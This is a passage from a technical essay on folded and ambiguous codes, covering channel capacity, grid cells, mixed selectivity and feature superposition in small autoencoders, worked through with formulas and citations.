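| Invertible + two branches | 3.05 | 6.09 | 1.89 |
| Invertible + four branches | 2.16 | 4.33 | 0.12 |
| Invertible + eight branches | 1.20 | 2.39 | −1.81 |

The overlap is the total minus 4.21 bits, because in every row the formulas give the channels the same joint information about s as the single channel in the first row. Two invertible channels overlap by 3.21 bits. Each uses most of its capacity to locate the signal roughly, so the second channel only repeats this and sharpens the estimate a little by averaging.

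We can think of the signal as a binary fraction. An invertible channel with 3.71 bits conveys roughly the first three or four digits, and a second invertible channel conveys almost the same digits again. A channel with four branches leaves out the first two digits and conveys the ones after them. The first channel supplies the missing digits, so the two channels carry nearly separate parts of the number. Extra capacity also adds more information in the branched channel. With two branches, a little more capacity there would yield 0.6 bits about x per added bit, compared with 0.15 in the invertible channel.

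### When the first channel loses track of the branch

The last row of the table is impossible. With independent noise, two channels that carry 2.39 bits in total about the signal can't convey 4 bits about x, so the approximation must have failed.

It fails because the formula for joint information assumes that the channels identify the branch, whatever their capacity. Folding the second channel into more branches lowers the capacity that the formulas assign to the first, which is the only channel that can tell the branches apart. For a uniformly distributed signal with constant noise, the width of a branch is 17 times the standard deviation of the first channel's noise, expressed in the units of the signal, when there are two branches, 4.6 times when there are four, and only 1.2 times when there are eight. With eight branches, the first channel often can't distinguish neighbouring ones, so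 the deficit of 3 bits, which counts as a saving in the formula, is largely a real loss.

The row with four branches is possible but optimistic. If the response rises and falls continuously, the two candidates on either side of a turning point lie close together, so the first channel can't separate them there. By a rough estimate, this loses about a third of a bit, so two channels with 2.16 bits each would convey roughly 3.7 bits about x instead of 4. The code with two branches loses only about 0.06 bits this way. A response that jumped back to its starting value at the end of each branch would lose less, because its candidates would always be a full branch apart. The number of branches worth using therefore depends on the capacity of the other channels and the exact shape of the response, which can't be determined from the deficit alone.

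### How far "optimal" reaches

In their worked examples, Bauer and Bialek choose the response shapes by hand and always keep one channel invertible. They show that replacing an invertible channel with a folded one saves capacity. This is weaker than showing that a search over every possible set of responses would arrive at a set with a folded channel.

These formulas also need care because setting derivatives to zero finds a stationary point, which is not necessarily the best one. With several channels, this point is not a maximum. It gives each channel the same z at every value of the signal, and channels can do better by taking turns.

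In the same example of 5 available bits and 4 wanted, with a uniformly distributed signal, suppose one channel responds only in the lower half of the range and the other only in the upper half. Neither response ever changes direction. In each half, one channel has the required z of 1/3, while the other is flat and indicates only that the signal is outside the half where it responds. Each channel carries about 2.60 bits, for a total of 5.21, which is less than the 6.09 bits for an invertible channel paired with a two-branch one. The two half-range channels overlap by 1 bit because both indicate which half the signal is in.

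Overlap can therefore be reduced without folding, but only folding can remove it, because monotone channels that read the same signal are always correlated. Suppose the first channel reports which quarter of the range the signal is in, and the second reports the position within that quarter. The first carries 2 bits and the second 2.21. Their outputs are independent, so the total is 4.21 bits, the same as for a single channel with enough capacity. Both channels are ambiguous: the first only narrows the signal to a quarter of the range, and the second, which has four branches, leaves four separate candidates. The code needs perfectly sharp boundaries between the quarters, which no noisy device has, but the folded codes in the table approximate it. In this sense the central claim holds up well, since the best code includes a folded response when channels have tight individual limits and something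 can resolve the ambiguity.

Ambiguity is useful here only because the capacity is split among several small channels, each with its own limit. If a designer could move capacity freely from one channel to another, a single invertible channel with 4.21 bits would be enough, and there would be no reason to fold anything.

The result also applies only to units that are ambiguous alone, not to units that are uninformative alone. In the two-branch example, the invertible channel alone conveys 3.00 bits about x, and the folded channel alone conveys 2.88 bits.

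Mutual information measures how much an ideal decoder could extract. The objective penalizes bits in the channels but not the computation needed to combine them. A decoder for folded channels has to use one channel to choose between readings of another, so a code that is optimal by this measure might be a poor choice for a system whose later stages can only add up their inputs.

### A budget of molecules instead of bits

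In a cell, the limit may be on the number of molecules that carry the message, rather than on the bits per channel. Lawson and Bialek (2025), in *When many noisy genes optimize information flow*, consider a single transcription factor (a protein that controls the activity of genes) that acts on M target genes. The genes don't influence each other, so they correspond to M channels that read one signal with independent noise. The cell can make only a fixed total number of messenger RNA molecules, the copies of a gene from which it makes proteins. It could divide them among a few genes, each with a precise response, or among many genes with noisy responses.

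The model includes only the noise that physics makes unavoidable. Molecules of the transcription factor arrive at their binding sites at random, and the number of messenger RNA molecules fluctuates as the cell makes and degrades them. Each gene's response rises smoothly with the concentration of the transcription factor. The optimisation varies the steepness of the rise and the concentration at which it is half complete. It also varies how often each concentration occurs, so the quantity being maximised is capacity in the textbook sense.

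Lawson and Bialek optimised the responses numerically for up to 30 genes. In the best arrangement, the genes are most sensitive at different concentrations, so together they cover the whole range. If the total number of molecules is fixed, the information grows as ¼ log₂ M, where M is the number of genes. Using 16 times as many genes therefore adds 1 bit, even though each gene has only a sixteenth of the molecules. Within the model, adding another gene is better than making the existing ones more precise, until the individual genes become so noisy that the approximation no longer applies.

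The channels in this optimum are weakly informative, whereas those in the folded code are ambiguous. The codes differ because different resources are limited. When each channel can carry only so many bits, repetition is the main waste, and folding reduces it. If the channels instead share a limited supply of molecules, repeating bits across channels is not wasteful in itself, and the problem is how finely to divide the supply. However, Lawson and Bialek assume that every gene responds monotonically, so their result can't show whether folded responses would do even better with the same supply of molecules.

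In their model, a system doesn't have to be tuned precisely. With 25 genes, there are 50 parameters to set, but most combinations of them barely affect the information. On average, each parameter can vary by more than one bit while the information stays within about 0.01 bits of its maximum. Bauer and colleagues found a milder version of this in the fly embryo, where more than 1 in 1,000 random settings of eight thresholds came within measurement error of the best one. Neither calculation varied the number of branches in a response, so they don't test how well folded codes tolerate such changes. But if near-optimal settings are this common, two systems equally close to the optimum can have very different individual units.

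## What does ambiguity cost when there is noise?

Noise causes two kinds of error in a folded code. A local error leaves the estimate on the correct branch but slightly off the true value. A gross error puts it on the wrong branch, possibly far from the true value. Folding shrinks local errors because the response is steeper, but it also makes gross errors possible. A code with many branches can fail abruptly once the noise is large enough to move the estimate onto the wrong branch.

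### A four-branch example

Suppose s is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The first channel outputs s, and the second rises and falls twice between 0 and 1, so it has four branches, each with a slope of 4 or −4. Each channel adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the correct branch, the precisions of the two channels add, so the local error is 0.05/√(1² + 4²), or about 0.012. Two linear channels with the same noise have an error of 0.05/√2, or about 0.035, which is nearly three times as large.

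In the middle of a branch, the candidates consistent with the second channel are 0.25 apart, and only the first channel distinguishes them. The decoder picks the wrong one if the noise on the first channel exceeds half that distance, 0.125. On an inner branch, which has a neighbour on each side, this happens about 1.2% of the time. If the standard deviation of the noise on both channels rises to 0.125, it happens 32% of the time.

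Even a 1.2% chance of picking the wrong branch matters if the measure is squared error. Each such mistake puts the estimate off by 0.25, so these mistakes add about 0.0008 to the mean squared error, while local errors add only 0.00015. Near the turning points, the candidates are closer together, so mistakes are more common but smaller. The table gives rough estimates of the root-mean-square error from both sources together, for a decoder that picks the most likely value.

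| Noise on each channel | Two linear channels | Linear + two branches | Linear + four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.0035 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| 0.125 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

At the lowest noise level, four branches halve the error. At a noise level of 0.05, most of that advantage is gone, and two branches do slightly better than four. At 0.125, the four-branch code is worse than reading the signal twice.

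Folding does better when measured by mutual information than by squared error. At a noise level of 0.05, the four-branch code gains about 1.5 bits of local precision over two linear channels and loses only about a third of a bit to uncertainty about the branch. The two measures give different results because mutual information depends on how uncertain the branch is but not on how far apart the branches are. Bauer and Bialek also solved the two-channel problem numerically and found that more branches conveyed more information at the same capacity, even when the noise was high enough to make their low-noise formula visibly inaccurate. A system that needs to keep squared error low could do better with fewer branches under the same conditions.

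### Shannon's threshold effect

This trade has been part of communication theory almost from the start. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, treated a message as a point in one space and the transmitted signal as a point in another, so a method of transmission is a map from the first space to the second. If the message is one number and the signal has two coordinates, the map turns a line into a curve inside a square.

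The two channels of the example give the coordinates of a point in a square. As s goes from 0 to 1, two linear channels trace the square's diagonal, which is 1.41 long. Shannon's example of this is double-sideband amplitude modulation, which sends every value twice and makes no significant use of the extra dimension. A linear channel and a four-branch channel trace a zigzag 4.12 long. The noise moves the received point about the same distance in both cases, but that distance is a smaller fraction of the longer line, and 0.05/4.12 is again 0.012.

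A longer line in the same square has to pass closer to itself. Shannon pointed out that noise does little harm until it reaches a critical value, at which the receiver can no longer tell which stretch of the line the message is on. He concluded that any system that tries to use the full capacity of a wider band will suffer from this threshold effect, with very bad distortion above the critical noise level.

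Above the noise threshold, repetition can be the better strategy. Röth, Shao and Gjorgjieva (2021), in *Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise*, maximised the mutual information between a stimulus and a group of neurons that each switch between two firing rates at a threshold. The best thresholds were all different at low noise, then merged at critical levels as noise rose. At high noise they were all the same, so the neurons repeated each other and averaged out the noise. The study doesn't test branches directly, because none of these neurons can fold, but it does show that overlap between channels is wasteful when noise is low and protects the code when noise is high.

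Röth and colleagues also compared two ways of reading the neurons. With two neurons and moderate noise in their spikes (the electrical pulses by which neurons signal), a decoder given each neuron's spikes separately received 1.30 bits. A decoder given only the total number of spikes received 1.01 bits, because the total doesn't show which neuron fired. Without noise, both received 1.58 bits.

### Grid cells

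Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, are the best-studied ambiguous code in biology. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many regularly spaced locations. The cells are grouped into modules, and those in the same module share the same spacing, or period. A module indicates the animal's phase, which is how far it is through the current period, but not which period it is in. The module is therefore an ambiguous channel with one branch for each period in the animal's range.

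Modules with different periods can resolve each other's ambiguity. In one dimension, for example, modules with periods of 3, 4 and 5 metres repeat the same combination of phases only every 60 metres. Fiete (2008) calculated that real grid cells, whose individual lattices have periods of roughly 1 to 10 metres, can represent position without ambiguity over a vastly greater range. This leaves spare capacity for correcting errors. If an animal with the three modules above stays within a 12-metre stretch and we count in whole metres, only 12 of the 60 combinations match a possible position. An error in any one phase always produces one of the other 48, so a decoder can detect it.

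Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) compared a grid code with a classical population code, in which each neuron fires around a single preferred location. Both codes had 900 neurons and covered a range of 256 units. The grid code had 18 modules of 50 neurons, with periods from 10 to 78 units, and each module's phase had noise of 10% of its period. The classical code used all 900 neurons as one group, which reduced its noise to 2.4% of the range, or about 6 units. They then treated the brightness of each pixel in an image as a location, and repeatedly added noise and decoded the result. After 20 rounds, the classical code's images were badly degraded, while the grid code's were still close to the original. This is a demanding test because any error left after decoding accumulates, as it does when an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

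To explain the difference, Sreenivasan and Fiete calculated the Fisher information of the two codes. Fisher information measures how sharply the response changes with location, and its inverse sets a lower bound on the variance of an unbiased estimate. If the tuning curves have the same shape, the grid code has more of it than the classical code by a factor of

(range / period)²

The range a grid code can cover grows exponentially with the number of modules while the periods stay the same, so this factor can grow exponentially too. The grid code doesn't reach the bound, because it gives up some local precision to correct gross errors. The advantage disappears if the range is about one period or less.

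They also discuss others' earlier proposal, which resembles the four-branch example, in which the decoder uses a monotone response to determine which period the animal is in. This works poorly over a long range because a single monotone response covering the whole range is too coarse to identify the period. Several periodic responses with different periods avoid the problem.

Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) reached a similar conclusion for nested modules, finding that resolution can improve exponentially with the number of neurons even if each neuron is noisy. But Fisher information describes only small errors around the true value, so it can badly mislead for codes with many branches. It can greatly overestimate the precision of neurons with several peaks, according to *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, which describes a model that guards against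 this with a "safety factor", a minimum ratio between successive periods. Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020) found that when neurons fire sparsely, codes that maximise Fisher information can be far from optimal in mean squared error. The simulation with images is more convincing evidence for the grid code than the formula, because its decoding errors include large ones.

Animals seem to rely on grid cells to estimate distance. *Distance by de-correlation* (2025) cites experiments in which distorted grid patterns were associated with errors in estimating distance, and in which damaging or inhibiting the medial entorhinal cortex made those errors significantly larger. These experiments don't show that the brain corrects gross errors as the theory suggests. Whether it can depends on the decoder. Sreenivasan and Fiete built a model network whose readout approximates the best possible decoding. A decoder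 that used only the overall similarity of two activity patterns, however, could determine the distance between two locations only up to about half a grid spacing.

### The fly embryo

The gap genes of the fruit fly embryo provide a similar combination of ambiguous signals. According to Bauer and Bialek, the embryo converts the gap genes' protein concentrations into nearly periodic patterns of gene activity with different phases that look rather like the responses of grid modules.

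Together, the four gap genes specify a cell's position with a precision of 1% of the embryo's length. If one cell in 600 misread its position by a quarter of that length, this would add as much to the mean squared error as a local error of 1% in every cell. So if the 1% is the root-mean-square error across the embryo, gross errors must be very rare, and the genes must resolve each other's ambiguities almost perfectly.

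Evidence from the embryo only partly supports the theory of folded channels. Bauer and Bialek say they are not modelling this or any other particular system, and they assume that the channels don't influence each other, whereas the target genes in the embryo interact. Biologists also still debate whether a single regulatory element can produce a response that both rises and falls.

### Random tuning curves

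*Random Compressed Coding with Neurons* (Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an ambiguous code can be good without careful design, such as the regular, well-proportioned periods of grid cells. In its model network, the first layer contains many neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves, spread evenly over a stimulus range from 0 to 1. A second, much smaller layer of N neurons adds up the first layer's outputs with random weights, so each of its neurons responds to the stimulus irregularly, with several peaks and troughs. Each second-layer neuron also has independent noise.

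In the extreme case where the bell curves are very narrow, the network can tell apart only a fixed list of L stimuli and assigns each one a random point in the space of activity. The probability of an error is then about

(L / √(2πN)) × (1 + q/2)^(−N/2)

where q is the variance of a neuron's signal divided by the variance of its noise. With q = 2, every two additional neurons roughly halve the probability. For 500 stimuli, 30 neurons give an error about 0.1% of the time, and 40 neurons about 0.003%. Each neuron is highly ambiguous, but with enough of them it is very unlikely that two stimuli have similar patterns of activity.

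The drawback is that every error in this version is a gross one, since neighbouring stimuli have unrelated patterns. Wider bell curves make the second layer's responses smoother, so that small amounts of noise usually produce small errors. If the width of the bell curves is τ, the mean squared error is approximately

2τ² / (qN) + (c / (τ√(2πN))) × (1 + q/2)^(−N/2)

where c is a constant of about 1. The first term comes from local errors and the second from gross errors. Halving τ cuts the first term to a quarter but doubles the second, so there is a best width in between. At this width, the error still falls exponentially with the number of neurons. In a classical population code with independent noise, it typically falls only as 1/√N.

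If the curves are narrower than the best width, the error rises rapidly because gross errors become common, while curves that are too wide reduce local precision only slightly. A designer who is unsure about the noise should therefore choose a response with too few folds rather than too many.

Blanco Malerba and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys, and took the data as evidence of this kind of compression. Their theoretical result is the stronger part of the paper. It shows that ambiguous codes don't need fine tuning to be efficient. This also makes real systems harder to explain, because an efficient irregular code could as easily have arisen by chance as by optimisation.

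### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of features. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes with different amounts of mixing, all using the same number of spikes. In its model, a stimulus has K features, each with one of n values, such as red or blue for colour. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of values of O features, and there is a neuron for every such combination. A code of order 1 is called a pure code.

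With two colours and two shapes, a pure code has one neuron each for red, blue, square and triangle. A red square activates two of them, and changing its colour turns one neuron off and another on. A fully mixed code also has four neurons, one for each coloured shape. It activates only one at a time, but a change of colour still turns one neuron off and another on. It therefore keeps the same distance between the two responses while using half the activity. In general, the squared distance between the most similar responses, divided by the energy of a response (the sum of the squared firing rates), is

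2O / K

so it increases with the order of the code. The result also holds if the cost is simply the number of spikes.

A greater distance makes errors much rarer. Suppose three features have five values each, and the whole response is nine times as strong as the noise in a single neuron. By Johnston and colleagues' approximation, a decoder that picks the most likely stimulus makes about one error in 700 with the pure code, one in 800,000 with the code of order 2, and one in 80 million with the fully mixed code. Mixed codes need more neurons, though. For six features with ten values each, a pure code needs 60 and a fully mixed code needs a million. When Johnston and colleagues included the energy needed to maintain idle neurons, an intermediate order was often best.

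The fully mixed code also trades local errors for gross ones. Its responses are all equally far apart, so when it makes an error, the decoded stimulus is random with respect to the true one. Its mean squared error is higher than that of less mixed codes when energy is scarce, and lower only when energy is plentiful. If neurons respond to a range of similar values, some errors fall closer to the true stimulus, but there are more errors in total.

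Johnston and colleagues' result is less favourable to ambiguity than it first appears, because a neuron that fires only for red squares is less ambiguous than one that fires for anything red. The benefit comes from the distances between responses, and rotating the code so that almost every neuron is active for every stimulus doesn't change those distances. With equal, independent Gaussian noise on each neuron, the rotated code is just as reliable, even though its neurons are hard to interpret one by one. So reliability alone doesn't favour either interpretable or ambiguous neurons.

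Johnston and colleagues looked for evidence in brain recordings from the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys that had to categorise moving patterns and, on some trials, also make an unrelated eye movement. Of 61 neurons, 40 were tuned to the category or the eye movement separately and 31 to a combination of the two. No decoder useful for the task needed these combinations, so Johnston and colleagues suggest that the brain mixes the features for reliability. This is possible, but they also note that random connections can produce mixed neurons, which would then appear whether or not they were useful.

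### When mixing does harm

Mixing can also make a code much worse. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (Orhan and Ma, 2015) examines scenes that contain several objects. Experiments suggest that a neuron's response to such a scene is a linear or nonlinear combination of its responses to the separate objects. Orhan and Ma found that, for linear or unbiased estimators, some common forms of this mixing severely impair the decoding of individual objects, usually more than greatly weakening the neurons' responses does.

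A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that two neurons respond to two stimuli:

r₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.4s₂ + noise

r₂ = 0.4s₁ + 0.6s₂ + noise

An unbiased linear estimate of s₁ has to cancel s₂ by subtracting one neuron's response from the other's. This also removes most of s₁ but leaves the noise, and the error variance is 13 times the noise variance. If each neuron responded to only one stimulus, the error variance would equal the noise variance, and halving the strength of the responses would raise the error variance only fourfold.

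The signs of the weights matter here, as they did in the earlier sum-and-difference code. If the second neuron responds to −0.4s₁ + 0.6s₂ instead, the variance of the error is only 1.9 times that of the noise, although both neurons are still mixed. With the original weights, the error is larger because the two stimuli produce similar patterns of activity. Adding responses in this way brings the patterns for different scenes closer, whereas the neurons for combinations in Johnston and colleagues' model move them further apart.

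The choice of decoder accounts for much of the remaining difference. Suppose both stimuli have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. An unbiased estimate from the first pair of neurons then has an error variance of 3.25, which is worse than ignoring the neurons and guessing the average. The best estimator for Gaussian stimuli accepts some bias towards the average and has an error variance of 0.53. Without mixing, it would achieve 0.20, so mixing raises its error variance by a factor of less than 3, compared with 13 for the unbiased estimate. Better decoders don't remove the problem entirely. Keemink, Tailor and van Rossum (2018), in *Unconscious biases in neural populations coding multiple stimuli*, found that estimates of overlapping stimuli remain biased even at low noise and fall into two clusters, although more complex decoders reduced the bias.

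The tasks also differ. Johnston and colleagues' decoder chooses from a finite list of stimuli, each with exactly one colour and one shape, while Orhan and Ma's has to estimate several stimuli at once. Mixing still helps when Johnston and colleagues' decoder has to report only one feature, so the harm from mixing in Orhan and Ma's task doesn't come simply from having to report features separately.

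A layer in superposition is closer to Orhan and Ma's case, because its activation is a sum of feature directions. Johnston and colleagues count such additive mixing as pure selectivity, so their result gives no reason to expect a benefit from it. If the layer has more features than dimensions, no linear decoder can give unbiased estimates of all the features. The decoder has to rely on sparsity or other knowledge of which combinations are likely.

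## When does it pay for features to share dimensions?

A layer with more features than dimensions can drop some features or let features share dimensions. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active. Sharing can limit errors to inputs on which several features are active at once, which are uncommon if the features are sparse. For independent features, sharing therefore produces less error than dropping when the features are sparse enough and similar enough in importance, and when the decoder is nonlinear. Strongly correlated features can share dimensions without loss even with a linear decoder.

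### Two features on one unit

The simplest case is the earlier one-unit code h = f₁ − f₂, in which each on/off feature is independently active with probability p. Its ReLU decoder errs only when both features are active, when it outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p², so the average squared error, summed over the two features, is 2p². If the unit stores only f₁ and the decoder always outputs 0 for f₂, the error is p. Sharing is therefore better when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2.

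Shi and colleagues work through this example and point out that a decoder with no information about f₂ would do better to guess its average. This reduces the error of the code that drops f₂ to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

| p | Both features share the unit | f₂ dropped, read as 0 | f₂ dropped, read as its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
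| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

As the features become rarer, the ReLU decoder's R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) approaches 1, but the best linear decoder's R² stays at 1/2. The linear decoder leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, so its total error is p(1 − p), the same as from storing one feature and guessing the average of the other. Sharing therefore gains nothing here with a linear decoder, however sparse the features are. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison for an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Its decoder can raise each reading to an odd power instead of applying a ReLU. The best loss of the linear version has the same order of magnitude as the best loss without overlap.

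These comparisons are exact, but they cover only particular codes and don't show that h = f₁ − f₂ is the best possible one. For example, h = f₁ + 2f₂ has a different value for each of the four combinations of features, so an unrestricted decoder could recover both features without error. A ReLU decoder can't, because its output for f₁ would have to rise, fall and rise again as h goes from 0 to 3. Whether a shared code is optimal therefore depends on which decoders are allowed.

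### Three directions in a plane

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with a positive value t, projecting h onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the decoder recovers all three features exactly. But if all three features have the value t, their contributions cancel and h = 0. An input with no active features also gives h = 0, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

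If two features are active with value 1, the projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU decoder identifies the right features but halves their values. Adding the same amount to all three features never changes h, so h determines only the differences between them. If at least one feature is zero in every input, a better decoder can set the smallest to zero and recover the other two exactly.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point in the plane. Different colours never share a point if each mixes at most two of the three primaries, but this restriction excludes salmon and white.

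The plane could instead hold two features in opposite directions, called an antipodal pair, with the third at right angles to both. The better arrangement depends on the feature values. A direct calculation for on/off features with the ReLU decoder gives an error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and 2p² for the pair, so the triangle is better when p is below 1/3. If active features instead have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the errors for rare features are about 0.375p² for the triangle and 0.333p² for the pair, so the pair is slightly better. Elhage and colleagues describe the triangle as the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. This seems right for on/off features but not for rare features with evenly spread values, the kind they used in their experiments.

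### The tied ReLU autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find such arrangements themselves. Their model compresses d features into m units and reconstructs them as

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

where b is a list of adjustable constants, or biases, one for each feature. The model is "tied" because it reads each feature along the same direction that it uses to store it. Training minimises the average of

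Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning the weight of its error in the loss. The features are independent. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of interference. In the linear model, it is never worthwhile to represent more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes this by making some interference free. If only feature i is active, with value 1, its interference with feature j costs

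Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

which is zero if the overlap is negative and the bias is not positive. A negative bias can also remove a small positive overlap, although it lowers the readings of active features too. Any remaining interference requires at least two active features and becomes rare as p falls.

In one experiment, a model had two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, training gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the four most important formed two antipodal pairs. At 90%, all five formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31, so this arrangement needs negative biases. Training reached these arrangements, but the experiment doesn't prove they are optimal.

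### Sparsity against importance

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with two features and one dimension to separate the effects of sparsity and importance. They varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Depending on the combination, the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension with the first or replaced the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

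They also calculated the losses of three candidate solutions: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, and storing both as an antipodal pair. The same kind of calculation shows why both sparsity and importance matter. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, and let the decoder guess the average of a dropped feature. Sharing then costs (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4), so sharing is better when

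p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

If two features are equally important, sharing a dimension is better when p is below 0.57. If one is ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16, because it also causes errors in the more important feature. Above that limit, the more important feature should have the dimension to itself.

This identifies the best of three candidates, but other weights may be better. Shi and colleagues cite a comment by Tom McGrath, who calculated the loss exactly for a version of the model without biases and found another regime, in which both features point in the same direction. This occurs when both features are important and not very sparse, even though they are independent. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates but left out the triangle.

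Training can also miss the best arrangement. At p = 0.05, five equally sparse features in a plane form a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, two antipodal pairs that leave it out have a lower loss than a distorted pentagon. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps. It has trouble moving from one arrangement to the other and often ends in the worse one. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. A large network is usually trained only once, so its arrangement of features could be further from the optimum than those in these diagrams.

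### Marginal returns to capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat sharing as a budgeting problem. Capacity here means the share of a dimension that a feature receives, the quantity Dᵢ defined earlier, which they write as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A dropped feature has a capacity of 0. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' shares of a dimension clustered at values that match geometric shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a solid with eight corners). Elhage and colleagues warn that these shapes may be partly a peculiarity of their model.

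For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reading along its own direction. This explains why both features in the one-unit code have C = 1/2, the same as the best linear score. It also explains the limit on the total. Cᵢ can't exceed the best linear R² for feature i, and from m units a linear decoder can explain at most as much variance as m such features have. So

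C₁ + C₂ + … + C_d ≤ m

If extra capacity always lowers the loss, the best allocation uses the whole budget. Let λ be the reduction in loss per unit of a small increase in total capacity. At the optimum, every feature that shares dimensions has a marginal return of λ. Otherwise, moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower return to one with a higher return would reduce the loss. A feature with a whole dimension may have a return above λ, since it can't receive any more capacity, and a dropped feature may have a return below λ.

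Whether sharing is best also depends on whether returns diminish or increase as a feature gets more of a dimension. Suppose two identical features compete for one dimension. If returns diminish, the first half-dimension given to a feature reduces the loss more than the second, so each feature should get half. If returns increase, the second half reduces the loss more, so one feature should get the whole dimension and the other should be dropped.

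### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues calculated these returns for a model with a different task. Instead of recovering every feature, it has to compute a single number, Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The model has m units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and its output is the sum of the units plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error is then

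(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where κ is the kurtosis, the average of fᵢ⁴ for a feature with variance 1. Kurtosis is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is active with probability p, and then has a value spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, so sparsity raises it. The error in representing features grows with κ in this loss, while the weight on interference stays at 2. Interference therefore matters relatively less for sparse features.

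With the best length for each direction, the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity for feature i is

2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

The sign of κ − 3 determines how this changes with Cᵢ. If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so returns diminish and sharing can be optimal. If κ is below 3, returns increase, and the best solution gives whole dimensions to the m most important features and drops the rest. At exactly 3, returns are constant, so sharing a dimension between equally important features works as well as giving it all to one of them.

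Above the threshold, whether a feature shares dimensions still depends on its importance. It shares if its importance is between 2v₀/(κ − 1) and v₀, where v₀ = √(λ/2). A more important feature gets its own dimension, and a less important one is dropped. When p = 0.05, κ is 36, so the most important feature that shares can be up to 17.5 times as important as the least important one. In a model with three dimensions and six features, five of them equally important, the sixth shares if it is between about 0.09 and 2.3 times as important as each of the others.

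This result describes a true optimum for the quadratic model, because Scherlis and colleagues also show that some set of weights achieves the best allocation. They trained models with other activation functions, including the ReLU, and found phase diagrams of the same general shape. But the kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model. On/off features have a kurtosis above 3 only when p is below 0.21 (or above 0.79), whereas sharing is better with the ReLU decoder in the two-feature example up to p = 1/3. More generally, sharing requires diminishing returns, and sparsity tends to produce them.

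The two models also share dimensions differently. In the autoencoder, features often form small groups at right angles to each other, and antipodal pairs are especially common. With the right rotation, each pair can have its own unit, which is then ambiguous between only two features. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so every unit responds to many features under any rotation. The task, as well as the data, therefore affects how ambiguous individual units are. Some units also become polysemantic for reasons unrelated to capacity.

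### From partial to full representation

The small models don't show what happens in wide layers with thousands of features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active on each input. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and one with directions of almost zero length, although all the features had identical statistics. As the width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature. The layers always represented more features than they had dimensions, so superposition occurred in both phases, with and without the split.

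It may seem odd for a model to drop some of several identical features. A dropped feature costs about as much as its variance, regardless of the layer's width. A represented feature suffers interference from the other active features in its group, and this interference is stronger in a narrow layer. Dropping some features therefore reduces the errors in the rest. Guo and colleagues estimate that the transition to full representation occurs at a width proportional to

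k̄ ln(d / k̄)

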